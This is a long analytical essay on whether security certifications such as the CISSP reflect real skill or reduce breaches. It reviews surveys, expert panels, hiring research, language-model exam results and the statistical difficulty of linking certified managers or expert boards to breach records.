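The commission was mainly worried about practitioners. It cited an estimate that the United States had about 1,000 people with the necessary specialised skills and needed 10,000 to 30,000. The country was especially short of people who could design secure systems and write safe code. The criticism applies less directly to a CISO, who has to document compliance because regulators and customers demand it. But a CISO who only documents compliance may have every policy signed and filed without anyone having checked that the backups work.

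The commission presented its verdict as its members' consensus, so it is informed opinion rather than measurement. It said credentials did not "demonstrably" improve performance, which is hard to dispute because ISC2 has published no study comparing CISSP results with later performance at work. The claim leaves open whether the credentials help.

### Who stood to gain

Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, told the trade publication Dark Reading that he agreed. He said certifications had mostly measured "soft skills", which had been enough 25 years earlier, before governments and organised criminals made the work very technical. He said someone could comfortably pass any of the common exams without knowing how to reverse-engineer the malware in a recent attack on Siemens systems.

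SANS created the GIAC certifications, which are mostly more technical than the CISSP and compete with it, so Paller's argument also favoured his own products. He was right that passing the CISSP does not show that someone can take malware apart. Few CISOs need to do this themselves, though they need to know when to call someone who can. He presumably used "soft skills" to mean knowledge of policy and management, not the ability to persuade or lead.

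The commission also recommended an independent board of examiners like the one in medicine. According to *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications* (Hoover, 2010), several people who wrote the commission's report had already created one, the National Board of Information Security Examiners, and some observers saw a potential conflict of interest. Mike Assante, who led the board and had not written the report, said the board did not aim to compete with existing certifications and would use more advanced performance-based tests, perhaps in simulated environments.

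In a 2010 mailing-list post, *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber*, Michal Zalewski found it bizarre that the commission criticised certifications, "probably rightly so", and then used this as an argument for a federal certification programme. Dan Geer, who sat on the commission, replied that he disliked certification too but thought it was coming. He wrote that demand for expertise exceeded supply, which increased the proportion of charlatans. If he was right, even a mediocre exam could help keep out people who know almost nothing.

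ISC2 responded with a survey of 700 security professionals. According to Kubota, who covered it for Federal News Radio, 69% of respondents doubted that a government-run board of examiners would close the gap between certifications and the skills employers needed. eWeek's *Cyber-Security Job Development Challenges Highlighted in Survey* reports that 69% thought the board was a bad idea, a slightly different opinion. Either way, ISC2 asked respondents to judge the commission's remedy and assumed that the gap existed.

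Hord Tipton, then ISC2's executive director, gave a better reply when he told Hoover that people think the CISSP means its holder is an expert in everything, "but we don't sell it that way". Even so, ISC2 describes successful candidates in its outline as competent in all eight domains, which a pass does not guarantee.

### How a credential could do harm

A weak credential may do harm by giving employers a "false sense of security". Suppose a company that cannot judge security skill hires a manager because she holds a certification. She knows what each framework recommends and answers the board's questions fluently, so the directors feel reassured and never ask for a test of the backups or pay an outsider to try breaking in. Without the certification, they would have known that they had little evidence of her ability, and might have checked.

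The harm depends partly on how the employer uses the certification. A company that treats it as a sign of basic knowledge, and then asks candidates to work through a realistic incident, is unlikely to mistake memorisation for skill.

It also depends on whether people can pass without being able to do the work. Critics suggest they might because the questions test recall, the content is out of date, the answers leak, or candidates study the exam instead of the subject.

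### Recall and understanding

Multiple-choice questions can test either memory or judgement, so the format alone does not show whether an exam rewards memorisation. For example, one question could require candidates to choose the definition of "least privilege", the principle that people should have only the access their work requires. Another could describe a departing engineer whose account runs the nightly backups, and require candidates to choose what the security manager should do first. Deleting the account at once would follow the principle but stop the backups.

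Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020), in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*, describe an attempt to test understanding with multiple-choice questions. A concept inventory is a test of whether students have grasped the basic ideas of a subject. The researchers wrote two, one for students who had finished a first course in security and one for students at the end of a degree. Each has 25 questions. They worked in stages:

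1. They asked 36 experts which ideas mattered most. Over several rounds of ratings, the experts settled on five, all related to thinking like an attacker. One was identifying potential targets and attackers, and another was devising a defence.
2. They held 26 one-hour interviews in which students talked through short scenarios, and recorded the students' misconceptions.
3. They used some of these misconceptions as wrong answers, so that a student who misunderstood the idea would find one of them tempting.
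4. They began checking the questions through expert review, further interviews and trials with students.

In one scenario, Bob gets an email that appears to come from his manager, Alice, who is abroad to present a new product. The sender writes that the airline has lost her luggage and asks him to send the technical specifications. Some students thought Bob should just send them, missing the possibility that someone else had written the email or could read the reply. A student may be able to define impersonation and still not think of it when reading an email like this.

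Concept inventories in other sciences have repeatedly shown that students who do well on ordinary classroom tests struggle with deeper questions about the same material. This supports the critics, because it shows that people can pass a test without understanding the subject. The evidence comes from students, though, and experienced security managers may better understand the ideas behind the terms.

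Sherman and colleagues describe the CISSP as "largely informational, not conceptual" and say much the same about Security+ and EC-Council's Certified Ethical Hacker exam. They do not report how many questions are of each type and know of no scientific study of these exams, so their description is expert opinion. ISC2 has also revised the CISSP outline twice since then. It could help settle the matter by letting independent raters classify its live questions as recall or application, and publishing the proportions without the questions.

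The project also suggests why certifying bodies might drift towards testing recall. The researchers expected writing 25 questions to be fairly easy, but were still validating them six years later. In security, the right answer often depends on small details and on what the attacker can do, so it is hard to write a question with a single best answer that is not obvious. Questions about definitions are much easier to defend if a candidate complains. ISC2 also has to keep its questions secret and replace them regularly. Sherman and colleagues avoided this by designing their tests to evaluate teaching. Several employers told them they would like a similar test for hiring, but the researchers had not designed or validated theirs for that.

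### What four experts thought of a software-testing certification

A more recent study looked at the criticism that exams reward memorisation in software testing, a neighbouring field where the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) has issued more than 1.2 million certifications. In *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens*, Garousi, Keleş and Değirmenci (2026) used ChatGPT, with human supervision, to gather and sort praise and criticism from sources such as blogs and forums. They then asked four experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how fair each criticism was and how accurate each piece of praise was.

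| Claim about ISTQB certifications | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **Criticism** | |
| Too much emphasis on memorisation | 4.50 |
| Mainly theoretical, not useful in practice | 4.25 |
| Not a proper measure of testing skill | 4.25 |
| Outdated content, slow to adapt | 3.25 |
| Little skill development after certification | 3.25 |
| **Praise** | |
| Basic knowledge and common terminology | 4.75 |
| Career advancement | 4.50 |
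| A structured approach and more efficient testing | 3.00 |

Two experts gave the memorisation criticism a 5 and two gave it a 4. The panel was reasonably balanced, since two members had a lot of experience with ISTQB certifications, two had never pursued one, and none held a formal role at ISTQB. But it had only four members, so if one expert had changed a rating by one point, the average would have changed by 0.25, the whole difference between the ratings for memorisation and theory.

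The experts also judged whether complaints were reasonable, and did not measure how certified people worked. Software testing differs from security leadership too. Several of the complaints concern ISTQB's foundation exam, which one critic said people could pass with a good memory and no practical experience. CISSP holders need four or five years of work experience in addition to passing the exam.

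The panel rated common terminology highest, with memorisation close behind. The two ratings are consistent, because people mostly learn a shared vocabulary by memorising it. The exams seem to teach the field's terminology successfully, but employers are mistaken when they assume that someone who knows it well can also do the work.

### Stale content, leaked answers and cramming

Paller's complaint that exams had fallen behind matters most for technical specialists. Someone who analyses malware needs to know this year's methods. Much of what a CISO needs to know changes more slowly, such as how to decide who is responsible for a risk or check that a company could recover from an attack. The software-testing panel gave only limited support to the complaint about outdated content and thought its fairness depended on the place and the version of the syllabus. For leaders, outdated content seems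 the least serious of the complaints, as long as they don't rely on the exam to learn about recent threats.

Leaked questions are a more serious threat, because they let people pass without even learning the material. For *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected certification questions from freely accessible websites, including free-braindumps.com, to test AI systems. Users of such sites tend to post questions they found hard or surprising, or that they expect to come up in the exam.

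The questions covered Cisco and Fortinet products and an industrial security standard, ISA/IEC 62443. Their presence online shows that exam-style questions circulate freely, but not that the exams still used them or that anyone has leaked questions from the CISSP. The researchers had to correct or remove questions with ambiguous wording or doubtful answers, so a candidate who memorised everything on these sites would probably learn some mistakes.

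A leak would not have to be enormous to matter. Under the Rasch model, someone half a unit below the passing standard has about a 38% chance of answering a question set at that standard, compared with 50% for a borderline candidate. If they have memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, their expected share of correct answers is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50,

so they look like a borderline pass. If ISC2 had, say, 2,000 questions in use, twenty candidates who each remembered twenty different ones could leak a fifth of them. Adaptive testing helps, because candidates see different questions, and so does replacing questions regularly. How well this works for the CISSP depends on how many questions ISC2 has and how quickly it retires them.

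The complaint about cramming is harder to assess because the two accounts here come from what testers said, not from observing their work. One software tester quoted by Garousi and colleagues said that anyone could "cram for a week and pass", but in ISTQB's own survey, 83% of certified testers said they had become more systematic.

Studying for an exam can teach candidates a good deal about the field if the questions cover it well. It fails when they learn to recognise the answer the examiners want and forget the rest a month later. The CISSP's experience requirement stops a complete novice from becoming a full holder by cramming, but a network specialist could still cram the domains she has never worked in. ISC2 could measure how much people retain by giving a sample of holders a new exam a year or two after they passed.

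### What it means when a language model passes

Keppler and colleagues tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on computer security questions. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since overtaken. The best models got perfect or nearly perfect scores on two sets of general multiple-choice questions. These questions are closer to the CISSP's broad subject matter than the product exams are, though they are not CISSP questions. On the Cisco questions, the top models scored 80% or more, and the researchers treated 80% as the typical pass mark for human professionals. They did not test any humans.

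*Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) found similar results on an exam for privacy technologists, who build privacy protections into computer systems. Two models scored 92.2%, above the 83.3% that counts as a definite pass for human candidates. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, just reached the minimum of 66.7%.

When a language model passes one of these exams, it shows that the answers can be worked out from written material, without experience of running a security department. This fits the complaint that the exams do not test leadership. It does not show that the questions require only recall, because models can also reason through a scenario.

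A language model's success on these exams does not show that people who pass lack skill. A model can state a fact about fire prevention because it was trained on far more text than anyone could read, while a person may have learned the same fact by fitting out a server room. People who know more about a field probably also have more experience in it, so their scores can indicate ability even if the questions do not test that ability directly.

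The smallest models provide a better clue about the questions. Keppler and colleagues called a question easy if at least two of three very small models answered it correctly, and this removed about half of their certification questions. If the models had been guessing independently among four options, the share would have been

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ ≈ 16%.

The small models therefore did much better on many of the questions than they would have by guessing blindly. Their training data may have included the relevant facts or the questions themselves, which were on public websites, or the models may have ruled out implausible options. Answering in any of these ways doesn't require much judgement about security.

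*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 questions from 30 ISTQB exams, then altered the questions and retested the best performers to separate memory from understanding. Their scores fell, which suggests that they had partly relied on the original form of the questions. A certifying body could do the same with human candidates by giving some a familiar question and others a reworded version that tests the same idea. If far fewer candidates could answer the reworded version, that would directly support the claim that the exam rewards memorisation.

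Questions that models get wrong do not necessarily test skill either. The models did worst on Fortinet's questions about configuring its own products, where the best score was 62.4%. Keppler and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the models' knowledge of one vendor's procedures. An examiner who rewrote an exam so that language models would fail it could easily end up testing obscure details that managers do not need to remember.

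Language models weaken one argument for memorising facts, because a CISO can now get a definition from one in seconds. But the best model was wrong on more than a third of the Fortinet questions, and a manager needs some knowledge to notice an answer that makes no sense.

### Why a leader might need broad, shallow knowledge

A CISO oversees people who know more than she does about their own specialties. She might discuss a supplier's contract with a lawyer, encryption with an engineer and insurance with the finance chief. She doesn't need to do their jobs, but she has to understand their concerns and notice when their plans conflict. A broad exam is a sensible way to check whether she has the vocabulary for this. The same knowledge can help a director notice that a reassuring report has left out suppliers.

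A framework is useful because its checklist reminds a manager of things she might forget under pressure and lets a new CISO see quickly what her predecessor did. It becomes a problem when managers follow it without asking whether it addresses their company's main risks. For example, a hospital manager who cannot update old scanners may need to isolate them from the rest of the network, whatever the standard advice on updates.

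The National Academies add that credentials can be useful signs of interest in and commitment to the field. Those signs may matter more for someone moving into security from general IT than for a candidate who has run security departments for fifteen years.

### Job knowledge tests do predict performance

The best reply to the memorisation charge comes from research on hiring in general. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined pooled results from many studies of hiring methods. They estimated a correlation of 0.40 between later job performance and scores on job knowledge tests, which measure what applicants know about the work. Only structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions, had a higher correlation, at 0.42.

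In an influential earlier review, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the correlation between job knowledge tests and job performance at 0.48. Researchers had often adjusted such correlations upwards to correct for range restriction, and Sackett and colleagues argue that many of these adjustments were too large. Their revision lowered most estimates, but job knowledge tests remained among the better methods.

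With a correlation of 0.40, someone who scores above the median on the test has about a 63% chance of performing above the median on the job. So people who know more about their work tend to do it better, perhaps because the knowledge helps them or because capable people pick up more of it.

Work sample tests, in which applicants do part of the job, predicted performance less well than written tests, at 0.33. The estimates come from different groups of studies, so they do not show that a written test would predict performance better than a practical one for the same job. Employers would still have good reason to want a penetration tester who has broken into a system before.

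The figure of 0.40 applies only partly to security certifications. An employer's test normally covers one job, while the CISSP tests everyone from network architects to CISOs on the same eight domains. A CISO's result may therefore depend heavily on questions about subjects she will never deal with in detail.

Employers also see only whether a candidate passed, not the score. If scores correlate 0.40 with performance and performance rises steadily with the score, reducing scores to pass or fail lowers the correlation to about 0.32 when half of the candidates pass and about 0.28 when 80% do. Leaked questions and coaching could lower the correlation further.

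Hiring research also relies heavily on supervisors' ratings, and a chief executive may know too little about security to tell a CISO's good work from confident talk. Directors have no supervisor in the ordinary sense. A test of what directors know about security might well predict how good their questions are, but the estimate from hiring research does not show that.

Scores on a well-made security exam therefore probably have at least some relation to how well practitioners work. The relation is probably weaker for CISOs, because so much of their job lies outside the exam.

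### Ten penetration testers

If written exams reward memory, a practical exam should at least identify people who can do the practical work. One small study offers a rough test of this. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten professionals, who had listed their certifications, to look for weaknesses in a university's real computer network for up to ten hours of active work each. Participants earned points for each valid weakness, with more for serious or technically difficult ones.

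At least four of the ten held the OSCP, the certification whose exam requires candidates to break into computers. These four scored 25.4, 26.4, 65.0 and 68.4. The first two were the lowest scores in the group, and the highest was 111.4. The highest scorer held other certifications from the company that issues the OSCP, but had also done a lot of research on the network before the official start.

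All ten participants found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system. This is consistent with the OSCP guaranteeing a minimum of practical skill, but people with other certifications succeeded too. The researchers asked about certifications and published discoveries when they chose participants, so the group probably contained few weak testers, which would hide some of the certification's value. The researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests.

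Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe certifications as reliable indicators of competence, citing employers' preferences and higher pay for holders. Employers may be right to prefer certified people, but their preference doesn't show that they are right. One of these four OSCP holders scored more than two and a half times as much as another, yet a client could not have used the certification to tell the strongest from the weakest.

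## Do organisations with certified security managers suffer fewer breaches?

Employers hire security managers largely to prevent breaches, but breach counts are an unreliable measure of how well they do it. A company can count only the breaches it notices, and good security teams notice more of them.

Companies with certified security managers can suffer fewer break-ins but record more of them if they detect a larger share. Suppose 1,000 companies with uncertified managers suffer 40 break-ins over some period and detect half, while 1,000 similar companies with certified managers suffer 32 and detect three-quarters. The first group will record 20 break-ins and the second will record 24. A researcher who had only those records would conclude that certified managers do slightly worse.

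### What breach records measure

Public records of breaches also depend on the law. Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 American states and the District of Columbia passed laws that require companies to promptly tell people about breaches affecting them. Companies could more easily hide breaches before these laws, so a manager who ran security in 2004 may have a cleaner public record than an equally good one in 2019. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. This result is hard to interpret because the laws could prevent some breaches while revealing others that would have stayed hidden.

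Candour inside the company also affects a CISO's record. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, point out that a CISO who reports to the head of IT may be reluctant to disclose flaws that make their boss look bad. Two equally competent CISOs could therefore have different records simply because they report to different people.

The number of breaches also depends on a company's attackers and budget. A bank attracts more capable thieves than a gravel supplier, whoever runs its security. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a working paper on company directors with IT degrees, found that larger American public companies disclosed more attacks of every type. Larger companies can presumably also afford more certified staff. Unless a researcher compares companies of similar size, certified managers may appear less effective because they work for larger companies.

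Slow detection also makes it harder to link a breach to the right CISO. The same paper cites an IBM estimate that companies take most of a year to detect and contain a breach. A CISO who starts in January may discover in March that intruders got in under her predecessor. Researchers therefore need to know when a breach began as well as when the company announced it.

### How many companies a study would need

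Publicly recorded breaches are rare. A dataset covering 2004 to 2021 contains 1,080 confirmed breaches in 70,606 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year), or about 1.5 breaches a year for every 100 companies. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* has a similar rate, with at least one attack in 378 of its 22,106 firm-years (1.7%). The paper's text gives this share as 1.9%, but that seems to be the number of attacks per firm-year, since some companies suffered several in one year.

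Suppose that having a certified manager cuts the yearly risk of a breach by a fifth, from 1.5% to 1.2%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of firm-years needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without a certified manager and p₂ the risk with one. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, and correspond to the 5% limit on false alarms and the 80% chance of detection. With the numbers filled in,

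n = 7.84 × (0.01478 + 0.01186) / 0.003² ≈ 23,000.

Over that many firm-years, the researcher would expect about 350 breaches without certified managers and 280 with them. The required number depends heavily on how much difference certified managers make:

| True reduction in the risk of a breach | Firm-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98,000 |
| 20% | 23,000 |
| 30% | 9,700 |
| 50% | 3,100 |

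The United States has roughly 6,000 public companies. If half of them had certified managers, a researcher would need nearly eight years of data on all 6,000, or about 46,000 firm-years, to detect a 20% reduction in breaches. If nine in ten had certified managers, the researcher would need about 140,000 firm-years, because so few companies would be left for comparison. The formula also assumes that firm-years are independent. Some companies are easy targets year after year, so the study would have to be even larger.

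A much smaller study could mislead whether or not it found a significant difference. With 1,000 firm-years in each group, the researcher would expect 15 breaches in the uncertified group and 12 in the certified group, and would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no significant difference would mean very little. A significant difference would probably exaggerate the effect. If the uncertified group had its expected 15 breaches, the certified group would need about six or fewer for the difference to be significant, which is a reduction of at least about 60%, three times the true one.

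A single company has even less evidence for judging its own CISO. At a risk of 1.5% a year, an average CISO has a 93% chance of going five years without a breach of this kind. A CISO who doubles the risk still has an 86% chance.

### Other ways to judge a security manager

Studies of more common events need far fewer companies. If auditors found a serious weakness in 30% of companies each year, and certified managers cut that rate by a fifth, about 850 firm-years in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

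Auditors can also find weaknesses that no attacker has used yet. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* cites research suggesting that replacing a chief technology officer can help a company fix weaknesses in its IT controls, so researchers already judge executives partly by audit results. But audits are a flawed way to judge certifications, because auditors and exam writers draw on many of the same frameworks. A manager who has studied for the exam knows what auditors like to see, and may get a cleaner audit without running a safer company. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing the company's defences instead of reading its policies.

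Firms that sell security ratings score companies on what an outsider can observe over the internet, rather than relying on the company's own account. Adams and Moore review research suggesting that such observations are related to later harm. One study found that companies with more open ports (points where a network accepts connections) had more incidents involving botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Another used misconfigured systems and malicious traffic from companies' networks to predict which companies would report an incident.

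A researcher can repeat these scans every month and see how the results change after a new CISO arrives. But a scan can't show whether an employee would fall for a fake email, or whether the CISO has persuaded the board to replace an old system. Managers who know how the ratings work can also fix the visible faults first.

Insurance claims would include some incidents that companies never make public, along with their cost, but they leave out uninsured companies and losses too small to claim for. Insurers may also refuse to cover companies with poor security, so insured companies are probably not typical. Claims are also rare, so sample size is again a problem.

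The severity of attacks may be a fairer measure of managers than the number of attacks, because managers have more control over how far an intruder gets than over who tries to break in. Adams and Moore cite a study of 50 organisations hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. Organisations with weaker security suffered more, while size and sector made no difference. If that held more widely, comparing severity among companies that had been attacked would avoid much of the problem with size.

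People who work with a CISO can judge things that scans and claims miss, such as how she behaves in a crisis, but they need to understand security. Lowry and colleagues found that directors without security expertise did not realise their oversight was mostly symbolic, meaning that it followed accepted practice without really testing what managers told them. Such directors may also be poor judges of a CISO. Fellow CISOs would know more, but a researcher should hide candidates' credentials from them to prevent favouritism.

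All of these measures require data that companies are reluctant to share. Adams and Moore write that companies fear for their reputations, and that privacy and legal risks also limit what researchers can collect. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised the US government on cyber strategy, recommended a national Bureau of Cyber Statistics to supply the missing data.

An easier option is to measure the security controls that managers put in place. Adams and Moore cite a survey of Israeli companies in which those with more controls were significantly less likely to suffer an incident. If certified managers got more controls installed than uncertified managers with similar budgets, that would be indirect evidence in favour of certified managers.

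### The Illinois survey

The most direct attempt to link managers' certifications with breaches is a survey from Illinois. Ukpere and Brown (2018), in *Examining the Level of Educational Factors on Reducing Data Security Breaches*, invited 434 information security managers from the panel of a survey company, QuestionPro, and 101 of them answered. They worked for small, medium and large organisations. They reported their education, certifications, training and experience, and how many breaches their organisations had suffered between 2012 and 2017. Ukpere and Brown then correlated each part of the managers' backgrounds with breaches:

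| Manager's background | Correlation with the breach measure |
|---|---|
| Highest level of education | 0.384 |
| Number of training programmes attended | 0.376 |
| Number of security certifications | 0.315 |
| Years of experience | 0.115 (not significant) |

Ukpere and Brown conclude that all four help to reduce breaches. But they label the outcome "number of data security breaches" in both their hypotheses and their table of results. Taken literally, a positive correlation with that number means that managers with more certifications reported more breaches. In their discussion, they instead describe a positive correlation with the reduction in breaches. They may have asked about a reduction in their questionnaire, or reversed the scale before the analysis, but they mention neither. Readers therefore can't tell whether the certified managers did better or worse.

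Ukpere and Brown also write that they accepted all four null hypotheses because significant relationships existed. This is backwards, because a null hypothesis states that two things are unrelated, and researchers reject it when they find a significant correlation. Ukpere and Brown count experience among the things that reduce breaches, although its correlation with breaches was not significant. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about a quarter of the time.

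They had also calculated that they needed 134 responses, but received 101. They cite an earlier study for the view that 100 would be adequate if the questions measured what they were meant to, and later write that 101 met the calculated number. The survey has a worse problem than this shortfall. A sample of 101 gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28, slightly below the correlation they found for certifications. The 95% confidence interval for their result is wide, though, from about 0.13 to 0.48.

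A bigger problem is that it's unclear what the managers counted as breaches. At the rate in public records, 101 companies would have had only about eight breaches in five years, and a correlation based on so few could depend on two or three companies. The managers may well have included smaller incidents that never became public, but Ukpere and Brown don't report the total number of breaches. Some managers may not have known their company's number, since the survey was aimed at people who "may have had access" to breach data. Three-quarters of those invited did not reply, and managers with an embarrassing record had an obvious reason not to.

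Ukpere and Brown did not control for the size of the organisation, its industry or its security budget. Suppose that size had a correlation of 0.6 with a manager's number of certifications and 0.5 with the number of breaches. Size alone would then produce a correlation of

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

between certifications and breaches, almost the entire 0.315. If the true outcome was a reduction in breaches, a generous security budget could produce the same pattern.

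The four parts of a manager's background also overlap, because people often take a course to prepare for a certification. If certifications and training had a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between certifications and the outcome would fall to about 0.12 among managers with equal training, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 101.

The order of events is also unclear. The managers reported the certifications they held at the time of the survey, but breaches from as far back as 2012. Some may have earned a certification because of a breach, or joined the organisation after it happened. Ukpere and Brown also counted certifications, which treated a manager with two entry-level credentials as better qualified than one with only the CISSP.

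The survey gives an employer no sound reason to prefer certified managers, or to avoid them.

### Spears's study in Texas

Ukpere and Brown say their results support a 2013 dissertation by P. D. Spears, *Education and the Degree of Data Security*. According to them, Spears studied security managers at small businesses in Texas and found that education, certifications, training and experience all helped to reduce breaches.

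Studying only small businesses would have made company size less of a problem than it was in Illinois. But Ukpere and Brown give no correlations or sample size from the dissertation, so their summary shows only what Spears concluded. Spears also relied on correlations, so differences in security budgets could explain the result in Texas as easily as in Illinois.

The two studies are not very independent either. Ukpere and Brown took from Spears much of their theory and the argument that 100 responses would be enough. They note that very few studies have looked at how the education of security managers affects breaches.

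### Studies of CISOs

Research on CISOs has mostly examined who gets the job and whom they report to. Karanja and Rosso found press releases from 55 companies that announced the hiring of a CISO between 2010 and 2014. Many of the new CISOs held certifications such as the CISSP, the CISM or one from GIAC. The press releases gave the experience of 26 of them, who averaged 22 years. Four in five came from outside the company.

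Karanja and Rosso recommend certifications to anyone who wants a career in security, but they had no data on how the 55 CISOs performed. They leave to future research whether hiring a CISO improves security and what experience and education make CISOs successful. Counting breaches in their sample couldn't have settled this, because 55 companies would together have fewer than one recorded breach a year on average. Certifications may also be more common in this group than among CISOs in general, because companies that issue a press release are likely to be proud of the person they hired.

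Some companies hire a CISO because they have had a breach. Karanja (2017), in *The role of the chief information security officer*, examined American companies breached between 2009 and 2015 and found that some responded by reorganising their security and hiring a CISO. Karanja and Rosso note that Target hired its first CISO after thieves stole data on more than 40 million payment cards, and that the luxury retailer Neiman Marcus did the same after losing data on 350,000 cards.

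Breaches can prompt companies to hire certified CISOs, and this reverse causality can easily overwhelm any benefit from the person hired. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies without a CISO, 100 suffer a breach. Afterwards, 60 of the breached companies and 90 of the other 900 hire a certified CISO. Of the 150 companies that now have one, 60 (40%) have had a breach, compared with 40 of the 850 without one (just under 5%). Companies with a certified CISO therefore appear about eight times as likely to have been breached, even though none of the breaches happened under a certified CISO.

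Counting only breaches that began after each CISO arrived would remove this error. The companies would still not be equal, because a company that has already had a breach may still have old, poorly designed systems that take years to replace.

Researchers also disagree about which failures to blame on a CISO. *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* lists accountability for security incidents among the topics that need more research, along with CISO turnover and tight budgets. If a company refuses to pay for an upgrade and intruders get in through the old system, anyone who judges CISOs by the number of breaches will blame the one who asked for the money.

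A newer project comes closer to measuring performance. Varghese and Bui (2026) write in *From Oversight to Resilience* that there is limited evidence linking CISOs' knowledge and experience to how well their organisations respond to incidents. They are using a language model to extract information from the cybersecurity sections of companies' annual reports. They will use this information to measure CISOs' capability and independence and companies' ability to respond to incidents, then compare these measures with what happened after breaches. Their conference abstract gives no results.

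The comparison with actual breaches will be the most useful part, because the measures of the CISO and of the response plans both come from companies' own descriptions and could rise together whether or not the CISO is competent. Unless Varghese and Bui separate certifications from degrees and experience, their results will not show what certifications contribute.

### What the missing evidence implies

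No sound published study appears to isolate the effect of a security manager's certification on breaches or on any other independent measure of performance. Surveys by certification providers, such as EC-Council's, do not provide this evidence because they rely on certificate holders' own accounts.

The lack of studies is not evidence that certifications are useless. Detecting a modest benefit by counting breaches would take tens of thousands of firm-years of data, and few researchers have had a dataset that large that also recorded managers' certifications. Research on job knowledge tests makes some link between certification and performance plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for security managers.

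How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the employer is deciding. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. At a risk of 1.5% a year, a company would expect to lose about $73,000 a year. The CISSP exam and first annual fee cost $884, so certifying a manager would pay for itself within a year if it cut that expected loss by just over 1%. If the manager also spent 100 working hours studying, valued at $75 each, the certification would have to cut the loss by about 11%. The benefit might last for several years, in which case a smaller reduction would be enough. A company could reasonably pay for the certification without firm evidence that it prevents breaches.

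An employer needs better evidence to rule out uncertified candidates than to pay a willing manager's exam fee. If the best uncertified candidate would have cut the risk by 20% more than the person hired, the rule costs the company nearly $15,000 a year in expected losses without the company ever finding out.

A researcher could get some of that evidence without waiting for thousands of breaches. Annual reports could help identify American public companies that have recently replaced a CISO, and the certifying bodies could confirm whether each new CISO was certified. Scans of each company's network from before the appointment and two years after would show how much its visible security had improved. The researcher would then compare certified and uncertified CISOs who had similar experience and had joined companies of similar size.

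This study could be much smaller than one that counts breaches, because scan results vary by degree. It would need about 175 appointments in each group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly modest effect.

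## Does security expertise among executives and directors improve results?

Studies of expertise among executives and directors mostly measure work experience or education, not certifications, and few measure expertise in security. Researchers usually look for executives who have worked in information technology (IT) or directors who have studied it. But running computer systems and defending them are different jobs, and their goals can conflict, as when a head of IT has to launch a new system on time and the CISO objects.

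The working paper *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* examines directors with IT degrees, and its list of "degrees" includes certifications such as the CISSP, the CISM and EC-Council's Certified CISO. The list also includes a master's degree in library science and a credential for Microsoft Office users. A director with any one of these counts as an IT expert, but a former CISO with a history degree and no credentials does not. The paper therefore can't show what a security certification adds.

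### Breaches and the people in charge

Four other studies compare companies' recorded breaches with the backgrounds of their leaders or how their boards are organised. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* covers chief executives, finance chiefs and chief information officers (CIOs), who run a company's IT. *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* (Smith, Tadesse and Vincent, 2021) focuses on CIOs. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) examines chief executives who once worked in IT and boards that share a director with a technology company. Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, examines specialised board committees and directors' careers.

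| Study | Sample | What counts as expertise | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* | Breaches from 2005 to 2017 | A chief executive or finance chief with IT expertise; a CIO in the top management team | Fewer reported breaches with each of them | Companies may report fewer breaches without suffering fewer |
| Smith and colleagues | S&P 500 companies | Disclosing a CIO; the CIO's experience and time in the job | More breaches at companies that disclosed a CIO | Companies that depend on IT may both disclose a CIO and attract attackers |
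| Li and colleagues | Fortune 500 companies, 2009 to 2018 | A chief executive's work in IT; board ties to technology companies | Lower risk of a breach at the larger companies | Neither measure covers security, and even the smaller companies are very large |
| *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* | 22,106 firm-years, 2010 to 2021 | Share of directors with an IT degree or a listed certification | Fewer attacks of three types, but no fewer in total | Hardly any boards had such a director |
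| Frank | 70,606 firm-years, 2004 to 2021 | Technology and security committees; directors from technology, security, consulting or the largest accounting firms | More breaches with most of these; fewer with security committees when Frank compared each company with itself | Companies change their boards because of breaches |

Of the two studies that cover CIOs, one found fewer breaches at companies with a CIO in the top management team, and the other found more at companies that disclosed having a CIO at all. Both could be right, because a CIO in the top team can object when colleagues want to cut corners, while a lower-ranking CIO may only hear about the decision afterwards. Smith and colleagues also found that the risk varied with the CIO's past technology experience, time at the company and number of other responsibilities, so whether a company has a CIO is a crude measure.

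Both studies used matching, which pairs each company with a similar one that lacks the feature under study. Matching accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as size, but not for what only insiders know. If a company appoints a CIO because its managers have discovered that its systems are in a terrible state, the company it is matched with may be much safer, even though the two look similar in the data.

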